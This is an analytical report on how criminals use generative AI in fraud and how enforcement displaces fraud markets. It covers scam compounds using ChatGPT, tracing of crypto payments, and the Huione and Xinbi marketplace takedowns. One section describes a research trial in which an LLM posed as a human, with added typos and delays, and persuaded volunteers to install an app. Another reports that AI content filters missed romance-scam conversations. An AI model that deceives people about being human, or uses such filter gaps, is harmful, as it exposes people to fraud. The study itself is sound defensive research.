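The study is more informative about who keeps the forum active. The 8.8% of its 50,761 accounts that were active in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of the content. This is partly because someone who posts once can appear in only one stage. But 89 accounts were active in all three late stages and at least one early one, and they wrote 6.8% of the content. Their median time on the forum was over two years. If AI methods do spread from hackers to launderers, they could spread through these people.

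Sundriyal and colleagues think few users move between the late stages, and they describe the users there as separate groups of specialists. They estimated that about 892 people would have posted about both banks and laundering, but only 259 did. However, the estimate appears to treat all the communities as equally popular, and only 2,065 people ever posted about banks. About 13% of them also posted about laundering, compared with 7% of all users. This difference may arise because very active users post in many communities, but the figures do not show that the groups are separate.

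### How a compound uses ChatGPT

Researchers can learn little from forums about scam compounds, which hire, train and supervise their own staff. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. A compound provides several scam companies with offices, dormitories and food, and its managers arrange protection from local authorities. The companies have personnel departments, training courses and quotas. Workers who miss a quota face violence, and inflated charges for basic amenities keep them in debt.

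The companies had broken the work into simple steps before they had LLMs. New workers needed no experience because they copied messages from a script. In the Myanmar division that the researchers mapped, about 260 of the roughly 300 staff did this work.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI in 34 of their 145 insider interviews, and all 34 insiders said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Most reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. They had orders to avoid Chinese models because their bosses feared surveillance by the Chinese government. Workers routinely used ChatGPT to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies based on a victim's earlier messages. They also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls.

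More ambitious uses were rarer. Some companies were testing AI-written opening messages, shared collections of instructions that had worked well, and using AI to let one worker chat with several victims at once. Nobody reported a company that had handed the whole trust-building stage to an LLM.

The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and several may have worked in the same places. Complete agreement among 34 people is still good evidence that ChatGPT was widely used in the compounds they knew, but not that the companies earned more as a result.

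### What a trial with 22 people can show

In the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, the LLM persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install an app, while the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers believed that both of their partners were human, and were asked to message each on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. Software made the LLM seem more human by adding small typing errors, delaying its replies, giving it a memory of earlier days, and sending friendly messages after a long silence.

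Ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) agreed to the LLM's request, and four (18%) agreed to the human's. Among many more people of the same kind, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65% for the LLM and from 7% to 39% for the human, so the ranges overlap. Because each volunteer dealt with both partners, the answers are paired, and the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level on a standard paired test only if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the LLM's.

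The evidence on trust is somewhat stronger. Volunteers rated their trust in each partner on established questionnaires, and the LLM scored higher. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The researchers attribute this to reasons unrelated to the study, though the missing answers could still have changed the result in such a small sample.

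The LLM may also have won because it was more available. Volunteers sent it roughly 70% to 80% of their messages, while the human partners were university staff who chatted as part of their working day. Constant availability would be an advantage in a scam, but it doesn't mean that each message is more persuasive.

This small trial showed that an LLM can keep up a false identity for a week with people who do not expect a machine, and can recover from mistakes as bad as forgetting a volunteer's name. Twenty of the 22 volunteers identified the AI, but only after the researchers had told them that one partner was an AI. The trial does not show how many people would send money to a stranger, or whether the deception would last for months. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, so it probably understates what an LLM can do now.

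Gressel and colleagues also tested three of AI companies' filters for harmful text. One flagged nearly 98% of conversations from an invented tax scam. None correctly identified any of 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, because a message that asks about someone's day is harmless by itself. The guardrails that frustrated the forum users therefore hinder scam compounds much less, since workers there mostly need the model to be friendly. The researchers did not test other defenses, such as an AI company noticing that hundreds of accounts behave alike.

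### Why the forums and the compounds differ

Part of the difference comes from the methods. Hughes and colleagues saw only what people chose to post in public, whereas Gressel and colleagues asked people directly. Many forum users might have said they used ChatGPT every day if someone had asked them. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the more serious uses of AI in fraud take place in professional operations that do not post on open forums.

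The rest of the difference probably comes from the resources each group already had. A compound has a steady supply of victims, senior staff who know how to extract money, and launderers to move it. When ChatGPT helps a worker answer in fluent Spanish, the compound can turn the conversation into cash. A beginner on a forum can buy the same subscription but may have no victim to write to and no account to receive the money.

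Larger groups also pay less per worker to learn how to use AI. Suppose a specialist who writes and tests instructions for the model costs $3,000 a month. A group with 260 chat workers would pay less than $12 a month for each of them. Someone working alone would have to pay the whole amount or spend his own time experimenting.

This evidence partly supports the view that large organizations gain most from AI. It suggests that compounds use AI better, but does not show that their share of the market has grown. It also gives little support to the argument that AI will lead criminal groups to bring work in-house, because the compounds did most of their own work before they had AI.

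If anything, recent UN reporting suggests more outsourcing. Southeast Asian syndicates now share services for laundering, trafficking and collecting data, according to a July 2026 assessment by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) described in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026). JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) likens the arrangement to "a corporate franchise". UNICRI (2026) adds that syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools to others. Small groups might then pay syndicates to use what a compound has, which would narrow the gap between small groups and compounds.

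### Are compounds replacing their workers?

If AI were taking over conversations with victims, compounds should need fewer people, but nobody has published yearly headcounts that could show whether they do. In 2025 UNODC estimated that hundreds of thousands of people worked in the compounds, some trafficked and some willing, according to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. UNODC's 2026 assessment reports workers from at least 80 countries and territories, and McPherson, covering it for Reuters, writes that trafficked foreigners still staff many of the sites.

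Recruitment is more revealing. Koroleva reports that job advertisements linked to the industry sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish or Norwegian, among other languages. A company that trusted ChatGPT to handle all its Norwegian conversations would have little reason to recruit Norwegian speakers. However, the recruits might be for phone and video calls, and some advertisements could date from before the companies had good translation tools.

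The insiders' explanation was that trafficked labor cost less than paying for the models. An existing compound has already paid the traffickers, so it only needs to compare the price of software with the cost of keeping its workers. Suppose it paid $5,000 for a worker who then costs $300 a month to house, feed and guard, and that software could do the same job for $400 a month. Switching would cost the compound an extra $100 a month. A new company that expected to keep each worker for a year would pay about $717 a month per worker, including the purchase price, and would choose the software.

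Full automation might therefore appear first in new operations without compounds, or in old ones that lost their workers in raids. Existing compounds would more likely give the people they hold better tools and higher quotas. AI would then increase the amount of fraud long before it led to anyone's release.

### Do scammers who buy AI earn more?

Companies that trace cryptocurrency payments say AI already pays off for scammers. The most cited figure comes from Chainalysis, which sells such tracing to governments and banks. Chainalysis found that scams with links to AI vendors took in $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for those without, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

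Chainalysis identified AI users by finding known scammers who had paid sellers of AI tools in cryptocurrency, according to Investment Executive. This method counts a scammer who pays for ChatGPT with a bank card as not using AI. Going by the insiders' account, it could miss much of the compounds' everyday AI use. Chainalysis therefore compared scammers who bought specialized tools through traceable payments with all other scammers, including some who use AI.

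The operations that buy AI tools may have been larger to begin with. Suppose there are 100 large operations that take $5 million each and 900 small ones that take $400,000 each, and that AI makes no difference to any of them. If 60 of the large ones and 45 of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers will average about $3.0 million and the others about $0.6 million. The buyers would average five times as much, even though AI added nothing, because large operations are more likely to buy the tools.

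Chainalysis's other figures suggest that the size of the operations matters here. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the AI-linked operations made 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the rest. It concludes that they reached more people and persuaded more of them. But they took in only about four and a half times as much money from nine times as many transfers, so if both groups ran for equally long, each of their transfers was worth about half as much. A fairer test would follow the same operations before and after they first bought AI tools, and compare them with operations of similar size that had not bought any.

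The totals behind such estimates also keep changing. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) estimates all illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2023 at $46.1 billion, up from the $24.2 billion estimated a year earlier, largely because the company had since identified more criminal addresses. Comparisons with official figures can also be inaccurate. Thomson Reuters gives the FBI's 2024 figure for crypto scams as $16.6 billion, 67% above Chainalysis' estimate, but that is the FBI's total for all internet crime.

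Tracing payments still reveals things that victims cannot report, such as which scams share a launderer. But the companies that do this tracing benefit when governments rely on their data. Burns Koven (2026) of Chainalysis told a US Senate committee that blockchain intelligence should be "considered foundational" for understanding fraud.

TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) scores AI adoption in cryptocurrency crime as a whole at 54 out of 100 in 2026, up from 28 in 2024. Scams score highest of the four types of crime. The index combines how common AI is, how many stages of the crime it touches and how advanced it is, with the company's experts judging what it cannot measure. A higher score therefore reflects the company's opinion that AI has spread, and does not show that victims lost more.

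TRM Labs also reports that the share of scam reports in which AI was part of the scam has grown about thirteenfold since 2022. That figure includes scams that only use AI as bait, such as fake "AI trading" platforms. The company separates out reports in which victims had only asked a chatbot about a scam. It also warns that a 400-fold jump in reported AI-scam losses in early 2026 started from a very small base and depended heavily on a single report.

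Between 2024 and 2025, the number of active ransomware groups rose 21% while total ransom payments were flat or slightly down, so the average group earned less. TRM Labs suggests that AI tools may have helped the new groups start. It has not seen AI used to move ransom money between cryptocurrency accounts, which other software already automates. The company says the main bottleneck is converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, which requires mules and accounts that pass identity checks. Sellers already offer AI-made documents and faked video to get past those checks, so AI may be more useful for opening cash-out accounts than for moving money between accounts.

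## How much fraud moves when one route closes

A fraudster who loses a marketplace or a supply of mule accounts can give up or find another way to carry on. Criminologists use the term displacement for crime that moves to another place, time, target, method, offence or offender after something blocks one opportunity. Sometimes a measure also reduces crime in places or among targets it did not cover, which they call diffusion of benefits. The difference matters for the bottleneck argument because a step that criminals can replace within a week does little to limit fraud.

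### Six kinds of displacement

*Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?*, a guide from the EU's crime prevention network (EUCPN), illustrates displacement with burglars and pickpockets. Displacement also happens in fraud, where it takes different forms.

| What changes | Example in fraud |
|---|---|
| Place | A seller of stolen data leaves a banned marketplace for a rival one |
| Time | Thieves make their transfers at night, after a bank's reviewers go home |
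| Target | Scammers turn to students after a campaign warns pensioners |
| Method | Banks start blocking suspicious transfers, so scammers ask for cryptocurrency |
| Offence | A phisher starts selling tickets to concerts that do not exist |
| Offender | Police arrest a mule recruiter, and a competitor takes over his customers |

After PayPal dropped them, some essay mills changed their method by switching to other payment services. Paper mills that move to another journal when one is delisted are doing something closer to changing place.

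Displacement can also be partial. If a bank prevents 100 thefts and 30 of them reappear at other banks, there are still 70 fewer thefts. Customers as a whole are better off unless those 30 cost more than the original 100 would have.

### Why many offenders give up

Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke gave the standard account of displacement in a 1987 article, *Understanding Crime Displacement*. They treat crime as a choice, though often a hasty one based on poor information. Each type of crime requires particular skills and contacts, carries its own risks and pays a different amount. An offender who loses one opportunity therefore switches only if he knows of an alternative that suits him and is worth the trouble.

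A romance scammer whose accounts a dating site has closed could in principle send fake invoices to companies instead. But his patience with lonely people would be of little use there. He would have to find out who pays a company's bills and what a real supplier's invoice looks like, and he would need a bank account in a plausible business name.

Many offenders do not think it worthwhile to look for another opportunity when one is blocked. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 book, only 43% said they would do so if they were prevented from committing a burglary. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for American police, predicts more displacement among career criminals and people who offend for money. Most fraudsters offend for money, and the staff of a scam company are also career criminals.

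Cornish and Clarke wrote about opportunities that disappear, but generative AI also creates them. Their reasoning suggests that AI could make offenders more likely to switch frauds in two ways, though no research on displacement has tested this inference. Offenders might abandon a fraud that still works because AI has made another one more profitable. They might also find it easier to switch when a route closes, because a chatbot can supply some of the skills they lack.

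Suppose a scammer who has lost his route is planning the next six months. A legal job would pay him $1,000 a month. Another fraud would pay $1,500 a month, but he would earn nothing while he learned it. If learning takes three months, the fraud brings in $4,500 and the job $6,000, so he takes the job. If AI cuts the learning time to one month, the fraud brings in $7,500, so he chooses the fraud.

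AI doesn't supply contacts, though, so it should help fraudsters most when they switch between frauds that use the same mule accounts and launderers, such as from romance scams to fake investment advice. It should help much less when the new fraud needs different partners.

### What 102 evaluations found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed research on situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder or less rewarding to commit, for example with better locks or identity checks, rather than trying to reform offenders. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 had looked for displacement or diffusion. Many had looked for several kinds, which produced 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

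The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a breakdown by type, which covers 572 of the observations.

| Type | Observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion are nearly tied only when the first row is included. In the other 300 observations, researchers found displacement in 28% and diffusion in 17%. These figures are probably the better guide to online fraud, which has no neighboring streets to benefit from a local measure. Even so, they could be misleading if researchers tended to look for a change of target or offence only where they already suspected one.

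The 26% is how often evaluators found any sign of displacement, whether one burglary in 50 had moved or nearly all of them, so it also doesn't measure the share of crime that moved.

To estimate how much crime moved, Guerette and Bowers used the 13 studies with enough data. They compared crime in three areas: the target area *A*, a surrounding buffer *B* that displaced offenders might move into, and a control area *C* that the measure should not affect. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after, the weighted displacement quotient is

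(*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀).

Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area, rise from 50 to 60 in the buffer and stay at 200 in the control area. The quotient is 0.05 / −0.20, or −0.25, which means a quarter of the prevented burglaries reappeared nearby. A quotient of −1 would mean all of them had moved, and a positive quotient means crime fell in the buffer too. In the 13 studies, the displaced crime was on average smaller than the reduction in the target area, so the measures still prevented crime overall.

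According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers separately recorded whether each study contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, and a few reported a finding without giving data. The center therefore recommends treating the percentages as a general guide.

### Why online fraud may move more easily

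Guerette and Bowers excluded studies of targeted police tactics, so their figures do not cover takedowns, arrests or raids. Reviews of police work in small high-crime areas reach similarly encouraging conclusions, but they are also about street crime.

Several of the reasons street crime stays in place are weaker online. Burglars prefer areas they know and are less likely to move to more distant ones, but an online seller can reach a rival marketplace as easily as the one that closed. Street drug dealers may also keep displaced competitors off their territory, whereas an online marketplace earns fees from new sellers and so has good reason to accept them.

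Organized groups can also move farther than a local burglar because, according to EUCPN, they have more money, knowledge and international contacts. EUCPN gives the example of human traffickers, who have so much at stake that they are more likely to relocate to another region or country. Scam compounds also depend on human trafficking.

Displacement is hard to measure even for street crime. Most evaluations cover only the immediate surroundings and a short time. They often compare one period before the measure with one period after it, so they cannot show whether displacement appears late or fades. Very few researchers have asked offenders what they did next. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that offenders may switch to crimes that are difficult to detect, such as internet fraud. Some of the crime that seemed to stop in those 102 evaluations could therefore have shifted to online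 fraud unnoticed.

Researchers also have trouble deciding where to look for displaced fraud online. Those studying burglary can draw a buffer around a neighborhood, but a scammer who loses his Facebook accounts could turn up on any platform, in any language. Cryptocurrency payments are a partial exception, because the transfers are public and specialists can often link them to a known market.

### Cheques and chip cards

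The center's guide includes one case of payment fraud, from Sweden. New identification procedures there greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no evidence that offenders had moved to any of the crimes they considered likely alternatives. Many of the offenders were probably opportunists who had used bad cheques because it was easy.

The chip on a payment card is much harder to copy than the magnetic stripe, but it doesn't protect online purchases, where a thief only has to type in the card number. After Britain introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s, counterfeit card fraud in British shops fell, while fraud on online and telephone purchases rose. Criminals also used copied cards in countries where shops still read the stripe.

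Some of that rise was not displacement, because online shopping was growing quickly and would have attracted more fraud anyway. Still, the contrast with Sweden fits Cornish and Clarke's reasoning. A thief with stolen card numbers already had most of what he needed to use them online, whereas someone who wrote bad cheques had no easy substitute.

### Attack-for-hire sites

Websites called booters let customers rent denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Booters are a cheap form of cybercrime as a service rather than fraud, but researchers can measure the attacks directly instead of relying on victims' reports.

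In December 2018 the FBI seized the websites of 15 booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It found that the seizures reduced attack traffic only temporarily and that one booter quickly resumed business under a new web address.

Other operations had similar results. *Assessing the aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) examines the most extensive campaign against booters so far, an international effort that began in December 2022. It reports that earlier operations often caused considerable declines, but that these tended not to last because customers moved to other booters. On forums, some users said they had switched sites, while others said they had quit or changed their habits.

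Operators also return after their sites are seized. The U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown* reports that police in Poland arrested four booter administrators, several of whom had run sites the US had seized before. Police seized another 53 web addresses in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026), so the market was still active more than three years into the campaign.

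These operations may have effects that the number of attacks doesn't measure. Vu and colleagues write in *Taking Down Booters*, their Light Blue Touchpaper summary of their work, that it would be a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and gamers and served only more committed criminals. Cornish and Clarke's reasoning would predict such a shift, since a teenager has little reason to keep looking for a working site. If so, the customers who don't return would mostly be those with the least at stake.

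There is less evidence on darknet markets. Lawfare quotes Chainalysis, a company in the field, as saying that closing markets such as Hydra led to "dispersion, but not total disappearance", with sellers moving elsewhere and new services replacing the closed ones. The summary doesn't include figures for how much trade was lost.

### The ban on Huione Guarantee

The clearest case of displacement in the fraud trade comes from Chinese-language "guarantee" marketplaces on Telegram. They hold buyers' payments in escrow, as trusted members did on older crime forums. Scam compounds use them to buy tools and stolen data and to launder their proceeds. A seller pays a deposit and opens a chat group under the market's brand. Deposits run into thousands of dollars for cybercrime services and tens of thousands for laundering, according to TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion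 in Total Volume*.

Huione Guarantee, the largest of these markets, had handled more than $27 billion since 2021. On May 1, 2025, the US Treasury named its parent company a primary money laundering concern, and on May 13 Telegram banned Huione and a competitor, Xinbi Guarantee. *The Tudou Succession* (D'Eon, 2026), a history of these markets published by the security company Flare, reports that more than 30 markets were competing for the displaced sellers within weeks.

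Payments into Huione fell almost to zero. By June 23, less than six weeks after the ban, another market, Tudou Guarantee, was taking in as much as Huione had before it closed, according to figures from the tracing company Elliptic reported in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. Xinbi rebuilt on Telegram within days, and TRM Labs found that its daily inflows nearly doubled between May 12 and December 22.

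*Telegram Hosting World’s Largest Darknet Market* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Elliptic later found Telegram's Chinese-language markets had become bigger than ever after a brief drop. By Elliptic's count, Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month. Some of this growth might have happened without a ban. The tracing companies also disagree about Tudou. TRM Labs says its activity fell by about 74% after the enforcement actions of 2025. The companies may have measured different periods, and each decides in its own way which wallets belong to a market.

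Huione had prepared for trouble. It bought 30% of Tudou in December 2024, five months before the ban, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). When the ban came, it told its sellers to move there, Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reports. Huione had also launched its own digital currency, which it claimed nobody could freeze, according to Lawfare. So the brand disappeared, but its owners kept a share in the business that replaced it, an advantage a small operator is unlikely to have.

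Huione also tried to survive by moving its users to a different messaging app, ChatMe, but few followed, and trade collapsed. Sellers were willing to change markets but apparently not to leave the app where their customers were.

### What Tudou left behind

Tudou closed its Telegram fraud groups in January 2026, after handling about $12 billion. TRM Labs links the closure to the arrest of Chen Zhi, Prince Group's chairman, who had used Huione's services to launder money from scam compounds. Much of Tudou's trade moved to Xinbi.

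Three smaller markets, Ouyi, Tiancheng and Timi, each claimed to have bought what remained of Tudou, and their announcements suggest how much a closed marketplace is worth. Tiancheng said it had paid 1 million USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, for Tudou's main channel and 360,000 USDT for more than 1,800 sellers' groups, or about $200 per group. Ouyi also claimed to have bought more than 1,800 groups, and it valued them at about $250 each and a single Telegram username at $400,000.

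These are advertising claims, and it is unlikely that both markets bought the same groups. But d'Eon confirmed that Ouyi controlled four of Tudou's usernames and that Tiancheng had taken over Tudou's real channels, keeping more than 570,000 members. If the prices are roughly right, the buyers valued an established name and audience far more than the individual sellers' groups. Tiancheng also offered Tudou's former sellers three months without service fees, whereas street dealers would be more likely to chase displaced competitors away.

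Sellers also change markets without a ban. Tajin Group, the subject of Recorded Future's *Tajin Group* (2026), sells phishing, card theft and laundering. It traded on the Dabai market from May 2025 to April 2026, then opened on Xinbi around May, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026). The markets let a seller use only one of them at a time. Tajin had also bought and sold at least 100 Telegram usernames, along with anonymous phone numbers. One account can hold several usernames, so customers may still easily find a seller who loses one.

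### Sanctions on Xinbi

By then, Xinbi was the main market still operating. Elliptic's founder, Tom Robinson, said Telegram took no further action after its 2025 ban. By September 2026, Xinbi had handled at least $24 billion and hosted more than 4,600 sellers.

That month the US government went much further than Telegram had (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). It imposed sanctions on Xinbi, seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets and obtained a warrant to seize the Telegram channels. Tether, which issues USDT, cooperated in the seizures. Xinbi's main channel went offline.

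The government's new sanctions also covered the developers of two services Xinbi could fall back on, a separate messaging app called SafeW and a payment service called XinbiPay. Xinbi had been encouraging users to adopt them since June 2025. Few did at first, but many more joined in January 2026, after Tudou closed. By contrast, the ban on Huione had left Tudou open, so Huione's sellers could move there.

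Seizing money may also damage trust more than banning a channel does. A seller can replace a banned group, but having money frozen by the government gives them a reason to doubt the next market that asks for a deposit. Xinbi told users it would switch from USDT to USDD, which is harder to seize. Robinson expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought this would be "very challenging". The first reports could not show how much trade would move elsewhere, so it is too early to call these measures more successful than the 2025 ban.

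### Raids on scam compounds

Researchers have studied raids on compounds less systematically than marketplace closures. In September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that a team it had sent to Madagascar had helped local police shut down 13 scam centers run by Chinese crime syndicates. Dozens of alleged leaders were arrested and, according to a US prosecutor, "quickly repatriated to China".

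The syndicates running fraud centers in Madagascar may have moved there from Cambodia and Myanmar to escape raids, or they may equally have been expanding while their older sites stayed open. To tell which, investigators would need to know when the centers opened and whether their managers, workers or crypto wallets came from a site that police had closed. Nobody has published a comparison of fraud before and after the raids, so it remains unknown how much fraud they stopped and how quickly the rest resumed.

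A compound should be harder to replace than a Telegram channel because its owner needs buildings, local protection and workers. Replacing the roughly 260 people who handled conversations in the Myanmar division would cost $1.3 million at the invented price of $5,000 per trafficked worker used earlier. But if the managers escape with their money, contacts and victims' phone numbers, they keep much of what made the business profitable. AI might then let them resume elsewhere with fewer workers, changing their method as well as their location.

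### What makes a fraud market move

Three features seem to predict how much of a fraud market will move. They come from a handful of cases that differ in many other ways, so they are best treated as hypotheses.

The most important factor in how much fraud moves is whether a substitute is ready. Card thieves could use stolen numbers online, and Huione's sellers could offer the same services to the same customers on Tudou. Closing several substitutes at once should therefore reduce fraud more than closing them one by one, if no others are ready to replace them.

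Reputation also has to carry over when a market closes. Xinbi came back under its original name, so customers could recognize it. Huione's sellers had to join another market, but Huione had told them which one. A closure does more lasting damage when customers cannot tell the real successor from an impostor. At least one claim to Tudou's assets appears to have been invented. Generative AI makes such claims easier to fake convincingly, and in this respect it could make criminal markets harder to rebuild.

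The last feature is ease of rebuilding. A booter can return with a new web address, while a scam compound needs a new location and staff. AI makes rebuilding easier where the work is writing, translation or code, so websites and sales material should reappear faster. It helps much less with replacing a frozen deposit or an official who has stopped taking bribes.

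## Where enforcement has most effect

Huione's sellers survived its closure because they could move to another market. Blocking a step in a fraud should therefore reduce fraud most when offenders would struggle to replace that step. It also helps if only a few companies control the step and they have both the power and a reason to act. The measure also has to avoid harming honest people who use the same service.

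Here is how five possible points of intervention compare on these tests. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Point of intervention | Who controls it | How easily offenders replace it | Cost to honest users | Incentive to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI providers | A few companies run the leading models, but anyone can download others | Easily for ordinary text | Wrongly closed accounts, monitoring of private chats | Reputation and law, since fraud costs them little directly |
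| Marketplaces and brokers | A handful of large ones at a time | Within weeks if a rival is open | Very low | Strong for police, weak for the app that hosts them |
| Delivery channels | A few big platforms, many phone companies | Quickly, by buying new accounts and numbers | Blocked messages, identity checks | Weak unless the law makes them pay |
| Gatekeepers | Thousands of universities, journals and employers | Easily if another gatekeeper accepts the same forgery | More work and delay for every applicant | Depends on whether the gatekeeper suffers from the fraud |
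| Cash-out | Two main card networks, many banks and crypto services | Slowly for bank accounts, faster for cryptocurrency | Delayed payments, closed accounts | Strong where banks must refund victims |

Researchers have studied cash-out most thoroughly, and the best evidence predates generative AI.

### Three banks behind most spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the businesses behind spam for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web links from spam. They visited the sites, worked out which sales organization ran each one, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the payments.

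A single sale from one Viagra advertisement involved many suppliers. A botnet emailed the advertisement. Its link used a web address from a Russian seller, a directory server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page ran on a machine in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan received the money. The pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

Spammers could easily replace their suppliers at several of these steps, even where supply looked concentrated. One Russian registrar, a company that sells web addresses, had supplied almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could use about 900 other accredited registrars, and many domains cost less than a dollar in bulk. Hosting was just as easy to replace, since 1,000 hijacked computers cost about $200 in Western countries and as little as $5 in Asia.

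Banks were much harder to replace. To take card payments, a seller needs a merchant account at an acquiring bank, which collects the money from the customer's bank through Visa or Mastercard. Three acquiring banks handled payment for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Levchenko and colleagues found no provider that would open an account for such a business in less than five days. When they repeated their orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

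The 95% is an estimate because the researchers did not buy from every site. They assumed that each sales organization used the same bank for all its sites, and their purchases supported this assumption with two exceptions.

They proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the few acquiring banks that served these sellers. This would give defenders a rare speed advantage, because a test purchase could identify a replacement bank within days, while the seller needed days or weeks to open an account there.

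### What happened when the accounts closed

Brand owners soon tried a narrower version of this. A company would buy its own product from a counterfeit site, identify the merchant account that received the payment, and complain to the card network. The network could then fine the acquiring bank or, in the worst case, bar it from issuing merchant accounts.

For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) gathered good evidence of the results of enforcement. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales organizations, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, and 429 of the orders succeeded. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints.

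A test purchase cost tens of dollars, while the seller could lose far more. Banks that accept risky businesses commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. A seller taking $1 million a month could have $600,000 held back and lose all of it. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

The researchers then looked at what happened to a seller's next order after one of its accounts went out of use.

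| Next order | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints drove sellers to other banks in both trades. But in the medicine trade, orders were no more likely to stop altogether after a complaint than without one. They stopped more often in software, though the percentage is imprecise because there were only 16 accounts. Some sellers had also begun to refuse the researchers' orders, so a failed purchase did not always mean the seller had no bank.

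McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One large software company complained about every organization that sold its products and about each new account they opened, so a bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble within weeks. By the end of 2011, a participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all the programs selling counterfeit software had closed. Chance also helped, because one of the four banks that handled most of these payments was caught up in an unrelated banking crisis at the same time. The medicine trade was larger and more profitable, and brand owners pursued it less thoroughly.

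The surviving sellers learned to look for test purchases. Fourteen medicine sellers telephoned customers to confirm their orders, and some asked for a scan of a driver's license. This also put off real customers. A marketer for one seller that demanded photo identification complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Two software sellers instead stopped offering the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for a complaint, and they kept their bank accounts.

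Others disguised what they sold. In 2010, close to 90% of the medicine payments carried the correct category code. By mid-2012, about 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. McCoy (2016) described illicit payment processors that automatically screened out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Defenders therefore lose some of their speed advantage unless they keep changing how they make test purchases.

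### When victims pay in cryptocurrency

Some sellers who lost their card accounts tried bank transfers, Western Union, cash on delivery or Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues report that Bitcoin and PayPal did not save the software sellers. A shopper who wants cheap software can go to another site that accepts cards.

A scam victim trusts the persona the scammer has adopted and, unlike a shopper, isn't comparing sellers. The scammer can spend an afternoon showing her how to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, and an LLM can give the same help in any language. Bitcoin's failure in 2012 is therefore a poor guide to scams. Cryptocurrency accounted for more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

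Cryptocurrency changes where defenders can intervene. Most victims still have to buy it with ordinary money, so their bank or the exchange can block the purchase. After that, the issuer of a currency such as USDT can freeze it, as Tether did in the Xinbi case. Offenders who want cash then need an exchange, a launderer or a shop that makes no checks. Because some of these services are lax, the case for acting before the money leaves the victim's bank is stronger than it was for spam.

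### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending money to another UK account, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The receiving bank's share matters most, because banks used to lose little when their customers acted as money mules.

Suppose a bank could prevent £3 million of scams a year by spending £1 million on finding mule accounts. If the bank doesn't have to reimburse victims, the spending leaves it £1 million worse off. If it has to reimburse half their losses, it saves £1.5 million in reimbursements and comes out £500,000 ahead.

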